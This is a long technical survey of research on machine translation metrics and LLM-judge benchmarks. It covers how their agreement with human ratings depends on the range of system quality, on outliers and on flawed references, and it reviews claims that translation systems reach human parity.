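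These failures came from differences between kinds of systems, and later results fit that explanation. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) note in *Tangled up in BLEU* that BLEU's correlation with human judgments for English and German varied from year to year between 2006 and 2016. It was low in most years up to 2012, possibly because strong rule-based systems received low BLEU scores. By the late 2010s, nearly all the entries were neural systems, and most metrics correlated highly with human judgments. BLEU's agreement with human judges therefore did not fall steadily as translation improved.

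### The errors that remain in better translations

Babych and Hartley (2008), in *Sensitivity of automated MT evaluation metrics on higher quality MT output*, tested whether BLEU becomes less informative as quality rises. They used 100 texts from a 1994 evaluation, each with output from four machine translation systems and one human translation, and adequacy ratings for all five. For each translator, human or machine, they measured how well BLEU predicted which of its texts people had rated higher. This sensitivity had a correlation of −0.76 with the translator's average rating, so BLEU separated good texts from bad ones less well when the translator was better.

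For comparison, they counted the organisation names a program recognised in each translation. For the French "le chef de la diplomatie égyptienne", the program recognised an organisation in a human translator's "the Chief of the Egyptian Diplomatic Corps" but not in a machine's "the chief of the Egyptian diplomacy". The sensitivity of this count barely depended on quality (−0.22).

Babych and Hartley argue that weak systems get words wrong, which BLEU can detect. Stronger systems get most words right, and more of their errors are in agreement between distant words or in how sentences connect. BLEU compares runs of at most four words, which reveal little about either kind of error.

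The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A correlation over five points has to exceed about 0.88 in size to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the ratings of the better translators' texts also varied less, that alone would have reduced BLEU's sensitivity. The alternative metric, the name count, had little sensitivity to lose, since its correlation with ratings did not exceed 0.25 for any translator. Across whole systems, BLEU correlated better with human ratings than the name count did, at 0.95 against 0.87.

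### The best systems at WMT 2019

*Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) compared metrics with human ratings of 233 translation systems in 18 language pairs. For English-to-German, BLEU's Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 0.969 across all 22 systems. The organisers then removed the weakest systems step by step. The correlation was below 0.5 for the top ten systems and negative for the top six and the top four.

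A single very poor system had produced much of the high correlation. Human judges and BLEU both scored it far below the rest, and one such outlier can raise the correlation even when scores for the other systems agree only loosely. Metrics showed a similar decline in seven of the 18 language pairs. Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human ratings were sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems.

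Mathur and colleagues disputed this reading. Removing systems one by one also shrinks the sample, so they kept the sample size fixed and moved a window up the ranking from the worst systems to the best. In German-to-English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgments for the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 for those ranked first to fourth. Swapping one system reversed the result, more because the sample contained only four systems than because of BLEU itself. Larger windows gave steadier correlations, with no consistent trend as quality rose.

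The results by language pair also didn't consistently link higher translation quality to weaker agreement between metrics and human judges. The best systems were close to human performance in four pairs. As the organisers narrowed the set to the top systems, correlations fell in two of these pairs, held steady in English-to-Russian and rose in English-to-Chinese. They also fell in English-to-Kazakh, where even the best systems were far below human quality. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show whether metrics become less reliable as quality improves.

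### How a narrower range lowers a correlation

Closeness alone can lower a correlation a great deal, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose that a metric's score rises in a straight line with quality, plus some random error. If the correlation is $r$, quality accounts for a share $r^2$ of the variance in the scores and error for the remaining $1-r^2$. Now keep only systems whose quality has a fraction $u$ of the original spread (standard deviation). The part due to quality shrinks to $u^2r^2$, but the error stays as large as before. The new correlation is

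$$r'=\frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

With $r=0.90$ and $u=0.3$, this gives $0.27/\sqrt{0.19+0.0729}$, or about 0.53. The metric and the typical size of its errors are unchanged, but those errors are now large compared with the differences between systems.

Mathur and colleagues' work on outliers provides a test of this explanation. They excluded systems whose human scores lay far from the median, which removed two of the 22 English-to-German systems. If the narrower range were the only reason for the lower correlations, one value of $u$ should account for every metric's fall, because all the metrics had scored the same systems. The last column gives the value the formula requires.

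| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers | Required $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| BLEU, other settings | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | none |

Explaining the decline in each of the first five metrics' correlations (ESIM is an early learned metric) requires a $u$ between 0.33 and 0.39. Because the published correlations are rounded, a single value of about a third would fit all five, so the narrower range can explain their whole decline. It can't explain the fall in the correlation for YiSi-2, a reference-free metric whose scores had set one terrible system apart but were otherwise unrelated to the human ratings. The correlation for BLEU with other settings also fell further than the narrower range would predict.

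Outliers can also make a good metric look worse than it is. In Gujarati-to-English, most metrics scored one poor system too high, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation with human scores from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation calculated without outliers.

### What the range does not explain

The formula can shrink a positive correlation but can't make it negative. Chance can make it negative, especially when only four or six systems are compared, so the negative figures from 2019 don't prove that BLEU gave worse translations higher scores. Better evidence of a problem with BLEU comes from Freitag and colleagues' paraphrased references for the same English-to-German test. With these references, BLEU ranked the seven best systems almost as people did. The paraphrasing didn't change how close the systems were in quality, so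 the wording that BLEU rewarded must have caused much of its failure with the original reference.

In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) measured the Spearman correlation between metric scores and human ratings of individual translations from WMT 2023. They first measured it across English-to-German translations of many sources, then among translations of the same source, and finally among only the high-quality translations of the same source. They counted a translation as high-quality if annotators had marked no major errors in it under MQM. They used the same number of translations each time, so sample size can't explain the differences in correlation.

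| Metric | Different sources | Same source | Same source, high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The learned metrics agreed less with human judges when comparing translations of the same source text. Part of their success had come from detecting which texts produce poor translations, which doesn't help anyone choose between two translations of one text. Agreement fell further among high-quality translations. Human scores for these lie in a narrow band and often tie, so some of this further decline was inevitable.

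However, the narrow band should have lowered the correlations of equally good metrics equally, and they fell by different amounts. COMET, CometKiwi-XXL and GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge that prompts GPT-4 to mark errors, all had correlations of 0.46 with human scores on translations of the same source. Among the high-quality translations, the correlations fell to 0.20, 0.33 and 0.37. The other two must measure something about good translations that COMET doesn't. Ties may explain part of the difference, because a judge that lists errors can give two flawless translations the same score, while most metrics almost never do.

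Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether metrics can identify translations with no marked errors, which made up 19% to 63% of the translations in the WMT collections they examined. Nine of 15 metrics did not score these translations near the top of their scales. GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4, identified them best overall, but it often rated GPT-4's own translations as flawless when people had found errors in them.

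However, Mathur and colleagues cite 2019 work by Fomicheva and Specia, which found that metrics scoring single sentences distinguished among good translations better than among bad ones. The effect of quality may depend on the metric, and on whether it compares sentences, texts or systems.

### How much a difference in score means

Developers usually want to know whether a new system is better than an old one and seldom need a correlation, so Mathur and colleagues also examined 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT 2019. For each pair, they checked whether the differences in BLEU and in human ratings were each statistically significant.

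In half of the system pairs with no significant difference in BLEU, human judges still rated one system significantly better. When the BLEU difference was significant but no more than three points, judges saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even with gaps of three to five points, they rated about a quarter of the pairs as similar in quality. Most papers published at the time claimed gains of one or two points.

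Requiring a large gap in BLEU would reject many real improvements, but accepting small gaps would also accept many changes that people don't notice. Mathur and colleagues recommended chrF, YiSi-1 and ESIM over BLEU because they made fewer errors. Combining metrics would have limited benefit, though, because more than half of each metric's wrong decisions were shared by all five metrics they compared.

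### Metrics in 2025 and 2026

WMT has since changed how it tests metrics. As *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts, researchers responded to the outlier problem with pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as human judges do. An outlier can't dominate this measure as it can a Pearson correlation. In 2024, WMT made a refined version, soft pairwise accuracy, its official measure of how well metrics rank systems. It gives partial credit based on how certain the human and metric rankings of each pair are. Both measures are still affected by the range of system quality, because a test with many widely separated systems contains many pairs that are easy to order.

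Learned metrics have kept their lead over BLEU, even in Esperanto, which was not in the human ratings used to train them. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), MetricX agreed best with human judges, and COMET came close. BLEU's agreement with the judges was close to chance for translations from Spanish into Esperanto and moderate in the other direction.

Results among closely matched systems remain fragile. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares nine systems under two test conditions. Between the two, the tau of chrF and a document-level BLEU rose from 0.67 to 0.89, which means that wrongly ordered pairs fell from six to two of 36. Average human scores ran only from 78.6 to 90.9 out of 100, and the scores of the reference-free metric MetricX-24-QE covered 0.84 points of a 25-point scale. The researchers suggest that small fluctuations can therefore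 reverse ranks, but a metric that uses a tiny part of its scale can still rank systems well if its errors are even smaller.

In a doctoral thesis, Proietti (2026) addresses the problem by using source texts that are harder to translate, to widen the differences between systems again, and a metric that compares two translations directly. The direct comparison improved accuracy on high-quality output.

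### When other annotators agree no better than a metric

Low agreement between metrics and human judges is hard to interpret without knowing how well the judges agree with each other. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) compared the two in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, using WMT test sets that several people had annotated. They treated one set of MQM annotations as correct, then ranked the metrics and the remaining annotators together by their agreement with it. No rater contributed to more than one of the sets being compared, since that would have inflated human agreement.

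The table shows soft pairwise accuracy, in per cent, for a leading metric and for the other MQM annotators.

| Test | Leading metric | Other MQM annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, English to German | BLEURT-0.2: 86.8 | 96.5, 90.4 |
| 2020, Chinese to English | BLEURT-0.2: 72.6 | 92.1, 88.1 |
| 2022, English to German | MetricX-23-QE: 94.9 | 94.5, 92.6 |
| 2022, English to Chinese | MetricX-23: 87.7 | 87.2, 80.8 |
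| 2023, English to German | GEMBA-MQM: 94.5 | 93.5, 93.2, 88.9 |
| 2023, Chinese to English | GEMBA-MQM: 93.2 | 95.5, 95.2 |

In the 2020 tests, the annotators scored clearly higher than BLEURT, a learned metric. From 2022, the best metrics scored about as well as people, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. On single segments, metrics often scored higher than people. In the 2024 English-to-Spanish test, a person using the cheaper ESA protocol scored 80.1, while CometKiwi-XXL scored 86.1.

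Proietti and colleagues don't conclude that metrics now judge as well as people. Some of the human annotations may be poor. The 2023 English-to-German comparison used only 145 segments, and most of its annotators fell into the same statistical group as BLEU. The segment measure also favours metrics because they give finely graded scores, while people give a few round ones. The translations may also have been too easy to tell apart by style alone, since a metric that judged only fluency tied with a human annotator.

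Proietti and colleagues' deeper doubt is whether a metric that outranks a human annotator is actually better at judging translations. If each annotator's scores reflected true quality plus errors that nobody else shared, a metric could agree with annotator A more closely than annotator B does only by tracking quality better than B. But if the metric and A share errors, perhaps because both penalise the same matters of style, the metric can agree with A more closely than B does without judging quality better. Learned metrics are vulnerable to this because their developers train them on earlier WMT ratings. Proietti and colleagues cite one group that reached exceptionally high agreement by fitting a metric to the raters themselves.

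Shared biases can also determine which of two metrics looks better. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) shows that WMT's standard test favours metrics that emphasise adequacy over those that emphasise fluency. CometKiwi significantly outperformed a version of MetricX in that test, but MetricX ranked higher when the researchers added artificial systems to balance the two qualities.

Low agreement with human annotators can still expose a bad metric. If annotators agree closely with one another but much less with a metric, as happened with BLEURT in Chinese-to-English in 2020, the metric is missing something that people see. Once a metric agrees with the annotators as well as they agree with one another, a further gain may mean that it measures quality better or that it imitates those annotators more closely, and the agreement score can't distinguish the two. Researchers then need a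 different test, such as translations with planted errors, texts from an unfamiliar field, or more careful annotations that agree better with each other.

### Agreement between preference benchmarks and Chatbot Arena

In 2024, length-controlled AlpacaEval had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena over 38 models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested Arena-Hard-v2.0, a 750-prompt benchmark that also compares every model with one anchor. The study used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor, with DeepSeek-v3 as the judge. Kendall's tau with the Arena ranking averaged 0.48 across the anchors and ranged from 0.32 to 0.58.

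Some of the gap between the Spearman correlation of 0.98 and the tau of 0.48 arises because tau is usually lower. If the models' scores follow a normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.98 corresponds to a tau of about 0.88. The remaining difference is large, because the benchmark and the Arena order 6% of pairs differently at a tau of 0.88 and 26% at 0.48.

A narrower range of models could account for the rest, but only if the 22 models had less than a fifth of the spread in quality of the earlier 38. Converting both figures to Pearson correlations and applying the range formula gives a $u$ of about 0.18. A spread that narrow is conceivable, since the 22 were all fairly recent and capable when the researchers chose them, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out. The two studies also used different prompts and judges, and the Arena's voters and their questions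 had changed in the meantime. The gap therefore doesn't show whether LLM judges have declined, or by how much.

Using a single anchor explains little of the disagreement between the judge and Arena voters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had the judge compare every pair of models. The ranking with Gemma 3 27B as the anchor had a tau of 0.96 with the ranking from all pairs, but only 0.51 with the Arena ranking. The judge and the voters preferred different models, so running every comparison would have brought the benchmark hardly any closer to the voters' ranking.

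That doesn't show which of them was wrong. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one LLM judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated above 0.6 with those of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did, and a judge model 64 times larger than the smallest one tested agreed with the crowdworkers no more closely.

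The panels worked differently, since the experts saw one another's scores before a second round, and Narayanan tested only one collection of summaries. Still, a benchmark that agrees poorly with the Arena's public voters might agree well with specialists, or the reverse, so "agreement with humans" means little unless the developers say which humans they mean.

Researchers could test whether AI judges fail among the best models by repeating the 2019 translation analysis on a preference benchmark. They would keep the judge, prompts and human votes fixed, and compute agreement for smaller and smaller sets of top models. They would also need to compute it for equally sized groups of adjacent models lower in the ranking, to separate the effect of quality from that of sample size, and to estimate how well two independent samples of voters agree on the same models. In Zheng and colleagues' early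 test, GPT-4 agreed less with people on closely matched models, which gives reason to expect lower agreement among the top models. That result doesn't show whether the judge misses something in strong answers or the answers are just harder to tell apart.

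## What happens to the score when an output is better than its reference?

A similarity metric lowers an output's score for departing from the reference, even when the departure is an improvement. This did little harm while professional translators were far ahead of software, because most departures were mistakes. It can do more harm now that systems often translate a sentence better than the person who wrote the reference. A preference benchmark that has a judge choose between the output and the reference should reward an improvement, provided the judge recognizes it.

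### How often systems outrank the reference

Kim and colleagues listed the human reference's rank in WMT's MQM campaigns from 2022 to 2024. Where the table gives two ranks, WMT had two references.

| Year | Language pair | Rank of the reference | Reference segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1 of 16 | 40.5% |
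| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1 of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1 of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12 of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8 of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2 of 15 | 31.8% |

A reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. This is probably because the systems had improved, not because the references had got worse. The references' error shares were no higher in 2024 than before, although the comparison is rough because raters and guidelines change from year to year. The English-to-Spanish reference had the lowest error share of all and still ranked eighth.

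But losing first place is weak evidence that a reference is worse than the best system. If the reference and five systems were equally good, a system would still come first five times out of six by chance. WMT therefore also sorts its entries into clusters. It tests which differences are statistically significant, works out a range of ranks for each entry, and starts a new cluster wherever the ranges stop overlapping. If a reference is outside the winning cluster, chance doesn't easily explain how far it trails the leaders. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that references were in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs.

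Human references did worse on this stricter test in 2025. Kocmi and colleagues found them in the winning cluster for 6 of the 15 language pairs that had a human reference, and in all six the reference also had the highest average score. The table shows some of the 15 pairs, with human ratings out of 100.

| Language pair, 2025 | Reference | Best system | Reference's range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
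| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 |

The Russian reference scored almost 13 points below the best system, but the Maasai reference scored only 0.2 points below. Annotators found both Maasai translations close to worthless, so even a statistically significant loss can be trivial. Kocmi and colleagues add that annotators' preferences in style and vocabulary may explain some of the results. This is one reason claims of human parity remain in dispute.

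In 2026 the best human work did better again. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) averaged the human ratings of 44 entries in that year's general task. Translations that people had written from scratch came first, and machine output that people had corrected came second or eighth, depending on whether the average was over documents or segments. Annotators rated different texts for different entries, so this ranking is only a rough guide.

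However, ten of the 16 language pairs in that study had no human reference. Kanojia and colleagues built pseudo-references for all 16 by having seven models translate each document and using reference-free metrics to choose a version. For about a third of the segments that annotators rated, the metrics chose a smaller open model's translation, and on those segments the pseudo-reference scored 14 to 17 points below each of six leading systems. With references like these, many outputs are better than the text a metric compares them with.

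Individual machine outputs can be better than a human reference even when the reference is better overall. The English-to-German reference ranked first in 2023, but when the organisers assembled a substitute from the best-rated segments, almost half of those segments came from machines.

### How a correction loses points

Suppose a source sentence means "The museum will reopen on Friday after the flood, but the top floor stays closed". The translator overlooks the second half of the sentence, so the reference is "the museum will reopen on Friday after the flood". BLEU scores three outputs against this reference as follows.

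| Output | BLEU |
|---|---|
| the museum will reopen on Friday after the flood | 100 |
| the museum will open on Friday after the flood | 60 |
| the museum will reopen on Friday after the flood but the top floor stays closed | 55 |

The only complete translation scores lowest. It contains the whole reference, but its six extra words get no credit, which cuts its four n-gram precisions to 9/15, 8/14, 7/13 and 6/12. The second output scores higher, even though it repeats the reference's omission and also loses the meaning of "reopen".

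An output can also lose points for correcting an error in the reference. If the source stopped at "flood" and the reference mistakenly gave the day as Thursday, an output with the right day would score 60, and one that repeated the mistake would score 100.

Outputs can also surpass a reference in style. After WMT 2025, a researcher re-annotated 40 English-to-Serbian documents and marked passages that were exceptionally idiomatic. These passages made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 5.7% in the output of GemTrans, a mid-ranked system. BLEU counts such a passage as a mismatch unless the reference uses the same idiom.

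A reference compared with itself gets BLEU's maximum score of 100, so BLEU can never show that an output is better than its reference. A learned metric that also takes the source text as input could in principle show this, but only if it was trained to rely on the source when the reference conflicts with it.

It doesn't follow that scores start to fall once systems overtake the reference. Suppose a test contains many separate points of content, such as names and days. The reference has a share $a$ of them right and a system has a share $s$ right. If their errors are unrelated, and they give the same wrong answer on a fraction $m$ of the points that both get wrong, they agree on a share

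$$A = as + (1-a)(1-s)m$$

With $a=0.95$ and $m=0.2$, agreement is 86% for a system that gets 90% of the points right, 90% for one that gets 95% right, and 95% for a perfect one. These scores rank the systems correctly, although the perfect system can't reach 100%. But a system that repeats every error in the reference and makes its own errors on another 1% of the points agrees with the reference on 99%, so it outranks the perfect system despite getting only 94% right. The ranking goes wrong when some systems share the reference's errors and others don't.

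The pseudo-references of 2026 fit this account. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation from scratch, human raters gave the pseudo-references an average of 78.0 and the human translations 83.7. Kanojia and colleagues then ranked 30 systems by chrF against each set of references. The ranking based on pseudo-references had a tau of 0.83 with the human ratings, and the one based on human translations had a tau of 0.82. The weaker references did no visible harm overall, at least with chrF in the six language pairs where the researchers could compare the two. But GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23% of the pseudo-references, had the highest chrF score against them and came only eighth with human raters.

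Kim and colleagues scored one human translation against another. The correlation between chrF, a similarity metric, and MQM scores was 0.14 where the reference was clean and −0.16 where it was flawed. MetricX's correlation with MQM barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.24. chrF appears to favour the wrong segments when the reference is flawed, but the result is hard to interpret because the scored translations had no marked errors, which should have left their MQM scores almost no room to vary.

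### When human wording counts against a text

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, measured a related bias. They asked whether metrics give machine text higher scores than human text that people rate equally good. For translation they used professional translators' ratings of output from WMT 2020. That year's tests had more than one human translation, so they could treat one as if a system had produced it and use the rest as references. They then fitted the model

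$$s = \beta_0 M + \beta_1 h + \gamma + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is the metric's score and $h$ is the human rating. $M$ is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text, $\gamma$ adjusts for each test sentence, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $\beta_0$ is positive, the metric overrates machine text. The researchers standardised the metric scores, so a $\beta_0$ of 0.5 means the metric overrates machine text by half a standard deviation.

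| Metric | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| COMET | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| COMET-QE (reference-free) | 0.13 | −0.17 |

BLEU overrated machine translations most in Chinese-to-English, and COMET overrated them less than BLEU did in both language pairs. The reference-free version of COMET underrated them in German. The pattern was similar for image captions, where $\beta_0$ was 0.43 for CIDEr, an overlap metric, and −0.04 for a reference-free metric.

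Kasai and colleagues suggest that people's wording varies more than machines' does, so a second human translation looks less like the reference than a machine translation of the same quality does. The German references included a deliberate paraphrase, which may be why BLEU's bias was only about half as large for German.

This suggests that a system could lose points by learning to write more like people, even if its translations were no worse. That isn't quite a penalty for surpassing the reference, because the model compares texts with equal ratings.

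### Attempts at repair

Some researchers keep the reference but measure quality relative to it. Noh and colleagues proposed one such method, RESUME, in 2024. According to Kim and colleagues, it subtracts a baseline for the reference from a metric's score, so that translations better than the reference get fairer scores.

Subtracting the reference's own score from each output's score can't, on its own, reward an output for being better than the reference. Every system loses the same number of points on a given sentence, so their order stays the same. With BLEU, the reference scores 100 against itself, so no output could finish above zero. Rewarding better outputs requires an estimate of which translation is better, and word overlap can't provide one.

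The same problem affects training. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), by Xu and colleagues, questioned training translation models to imitate human references, after finding that strong models' translations were sometimes better than the references. Imitation also doesn't teach a model to reject errors in the references.

In Xu and colleagues' method, as *InPars+* (2025) explains it, each training sentence comes with three translations: the reference, one from a stronger model such as GPT-4, and one from the model in training. Reference-free metrics score all three, and the scores determine which translation the model is trained to favor and which it is trained to avoid, so a human reference can become the example to avoid. Xu and colleagues report that the resulting 13-billion-parameter model matched and sometimes surpassed GPT-4 and the winners of WMT competitions. They conclude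 that outputs better than the references also cast doubt on reference-based evaluation.

However, their method relies on reference-free metrics to decide which translation is better, and such metrics are unreliable for single translations. Kanojia and colleagues tested three of them on translations that people had rated at WMT 2025. When comparing two translations, the metrics' scores matched people's choices only 56% to 58% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A selector that combined two of these metrics also chose translations in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents, often fluent Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh or Belarusian. A low score from such a metric is therefore poor evidence that a particular reference is bad, although averages over many sentences are more reliable.

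A more direct remedy is to write better references. Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) to raise the standard for human translation, and confirmed that their references were significantly better than ordinary ones. Outputs will surpass such references less often, but a similarity metric will still penalise those that do.

The Last Translation Benchmark, by Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), scores a translation by whether it follows set rules, not by how closely it resembles a reference. Contributors supply inputs that leading models translate badly, each with a correct translation and rules that any good translation must satisfy. In one example, the input says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, so both must be men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses,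 while the human translator used a masculine one. The rule forbids the feminine word, and an LLM judge checks whether the translation obeys it.

The rules cover only the difficulty that the contributor had in mind, so a translation can differ from the human one in every other respect and still pass. Improvements in those other respects don't change its mark, and no translation can score higher than a pass.

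### Which preference benchmarks inherit the penalty?

If the incomplete museum translation is used as an opponent, the complete one should beat it, provided that the judge reads the source and notices the missing clause. Under BLEU, the complete translation lost 45 points. The reference has no privileged score, since an identical text should tie with it. A weak opponent can bring models' win rates closer together, but it doesn't penalise a model for being better.

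In AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, GDPval and the summarization studies based on Reddit posts, the reference is an opponent that an output can beat, so the comparison itself doesn't penalize an output for being better. The judges may still miss a better answer, for instance because they favour a certain style or can't check a fact, but they can make that mistake without a reference too.

The penalty can return when a judge is shown the reference as an aid. A judge who takes the incomplete translation as correct might mistake the clause about the top floor for an invention. The evidence for this is thin and comes from translation. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that LLM evaluators rely too much on references and pay too little attention to the source. They also cite a 2017 study by Ma and colleagues, in which human annotators who saw poor references showed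 more bias and agreed less with one another.

MT-Bench, a preference benchmark, is exposed to this risk on questions where its judge is given a reference solution. If that solution is wrong and the judge relies on it, a correct answer may lose to one that makes the same mistake. If both answers contradict the solution, the judge may reject both and call a tie, so the better model loses only when its opponent shares the solution's error. That is most likely when the opponent is the model that wrote the solution (GPT-4, in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test) or a closely related model.

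An anchored benchmark can also show its judge a separate reference answer. The judge may then penalize an answer for differing from the reference even when it is better, however strong or weak the anchor is. The penalty would apply in full if a benchmark picked the winner by measuring which answer was closer to a reference, because correcting an error in the reference would count against the model.

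## When a benchmark says that models beat human work, what has been shown?

When a benchmark compares models with human work, models can beat that work, and their developers can announce that AI matches or outperforms people. Translation researchers had to assess such an announcement in 2018. Over the next two years, several groups repeated the evaluation with different judges, texts and sample sizes, and found that the human translators had been better. The same checks apply to GDPval, which compares AI models with professionals in many occupations.

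### Microsoft's claim of human parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. They counted a system as reaching human parity if there was no statistically significant difference between people's scores for its translations and their scores for human translations of the same test set.

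The evaluation used WMT's 2017 test. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Each of the nine entries received at least 1,827 ratings. The table shows six of the entries.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's top-rated system | 69.0 |
| Agency translators working from scratch | 68.5 |
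| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 |
| WMT's own human reference | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The first two did not differ significantly, which met the definition. But the system also scored almost seven points above WMT's human reference, a significant difference. If Hassan and colleagues had used WMT's reference as their human standard, the same ratings would have shown a machine outperforming people. They knew that this reference contained errors and had commissioned new translations.

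They also said that parity did not mean the system was better than people or free of errors, and that it might not hold for other languages, subjects or human translators.

If parity means that a significance test finds no difference between model and human work, a poor evaluation makes parity easier to reach. The test may find no difference because none exists, or because there were too few ratings or the raters were too careless.

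### Source texts that were already translations

At the time, WMT built each test set to be used in both directions of translation. Half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences came from Chinese news. The other half were English news sentences that WMT's translators had translated into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues suspected that this favoured the machine, because translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. They had five people rank the agency's, Microsoft's and Google Translate's English versions of each sentence, then calculated scores from the rankings with TrueSkill, which rates competitors from the results of individual contests.

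| Where the text originated | Human | Microsoft | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese news | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| English news | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |

Microsoft's system led on English news, but only the human translators' lead on Chinese news was significant. Toral and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Microsoft's crowd ratings. The system scored over 6 points higher on text originally written in English than on text originally written in Chinese, while the human translators scored only slightly higher.

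The human translations of that half were also weak in places. One English headline said that a loft in downtown Los Angeles "gets a cozy makeover". The human translator, working from the Chinese version, wrote "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Microsoft's system produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", which both professional raters preferred. Toral and colleagues suspected that the human translator was inexperienced or had poorly corrected machine output. The system was therefore translating easier text and being compared with human translations that were sometimes bad.

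*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) measured the effect of using source texts that were themselves translations in WMT's 2017 and 2018 tests. Almost every system received higher human ratings on these texts than on texts originally written in the source language. The average difference ranged from 1.7 points for Russian-to-English to 18 points for English-to-Latvian. Human rankings of the systems were usually similar on the translated and original halves of a test, but BLEU rankings could change completely. For Turkish-to-English in 2018, the correlation between BLEU scores on the two halves was only 0.11. WMT stopped using translated sources in 2019.

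### Single sentences and whole articles

Microsoft's crowd workers had rated sentences in random order, without the rest of the article. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested whether the missing context mattered. They used only articles originally written in Chinese, and asked professional translators to choose between the agency's translation and Microsoft's. The raters judged some texts as isolated sentences and others as whole articles. One group judged adequacy with the Chinese in view, and another judged fluency from the English alone.

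| Judgment | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, sentences | 103 | 19 | 86 |
| Adequacy, articles | 74 | 22 | 104 |
| Fluency, sentences | 66 | 36 | 106 |
| Fluency, articles | 44 | 57 | 99 |

Like the crowd workers, even professionals showed no significant preference when they judged the adequacy of single sentences. They significantly preferred the human translation when they judged whole articles. The fluency raters preferred the human translation for both single sentences and whole articles.

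The system translated each sentence separately, so it couldn't keep its wording consistent. In an article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine gave it three names, including "Twitter Move Car". Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) give another example in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*: the machine called an event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice such a change. The researchers, who included members of both earlier teams, also found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in the machine's.

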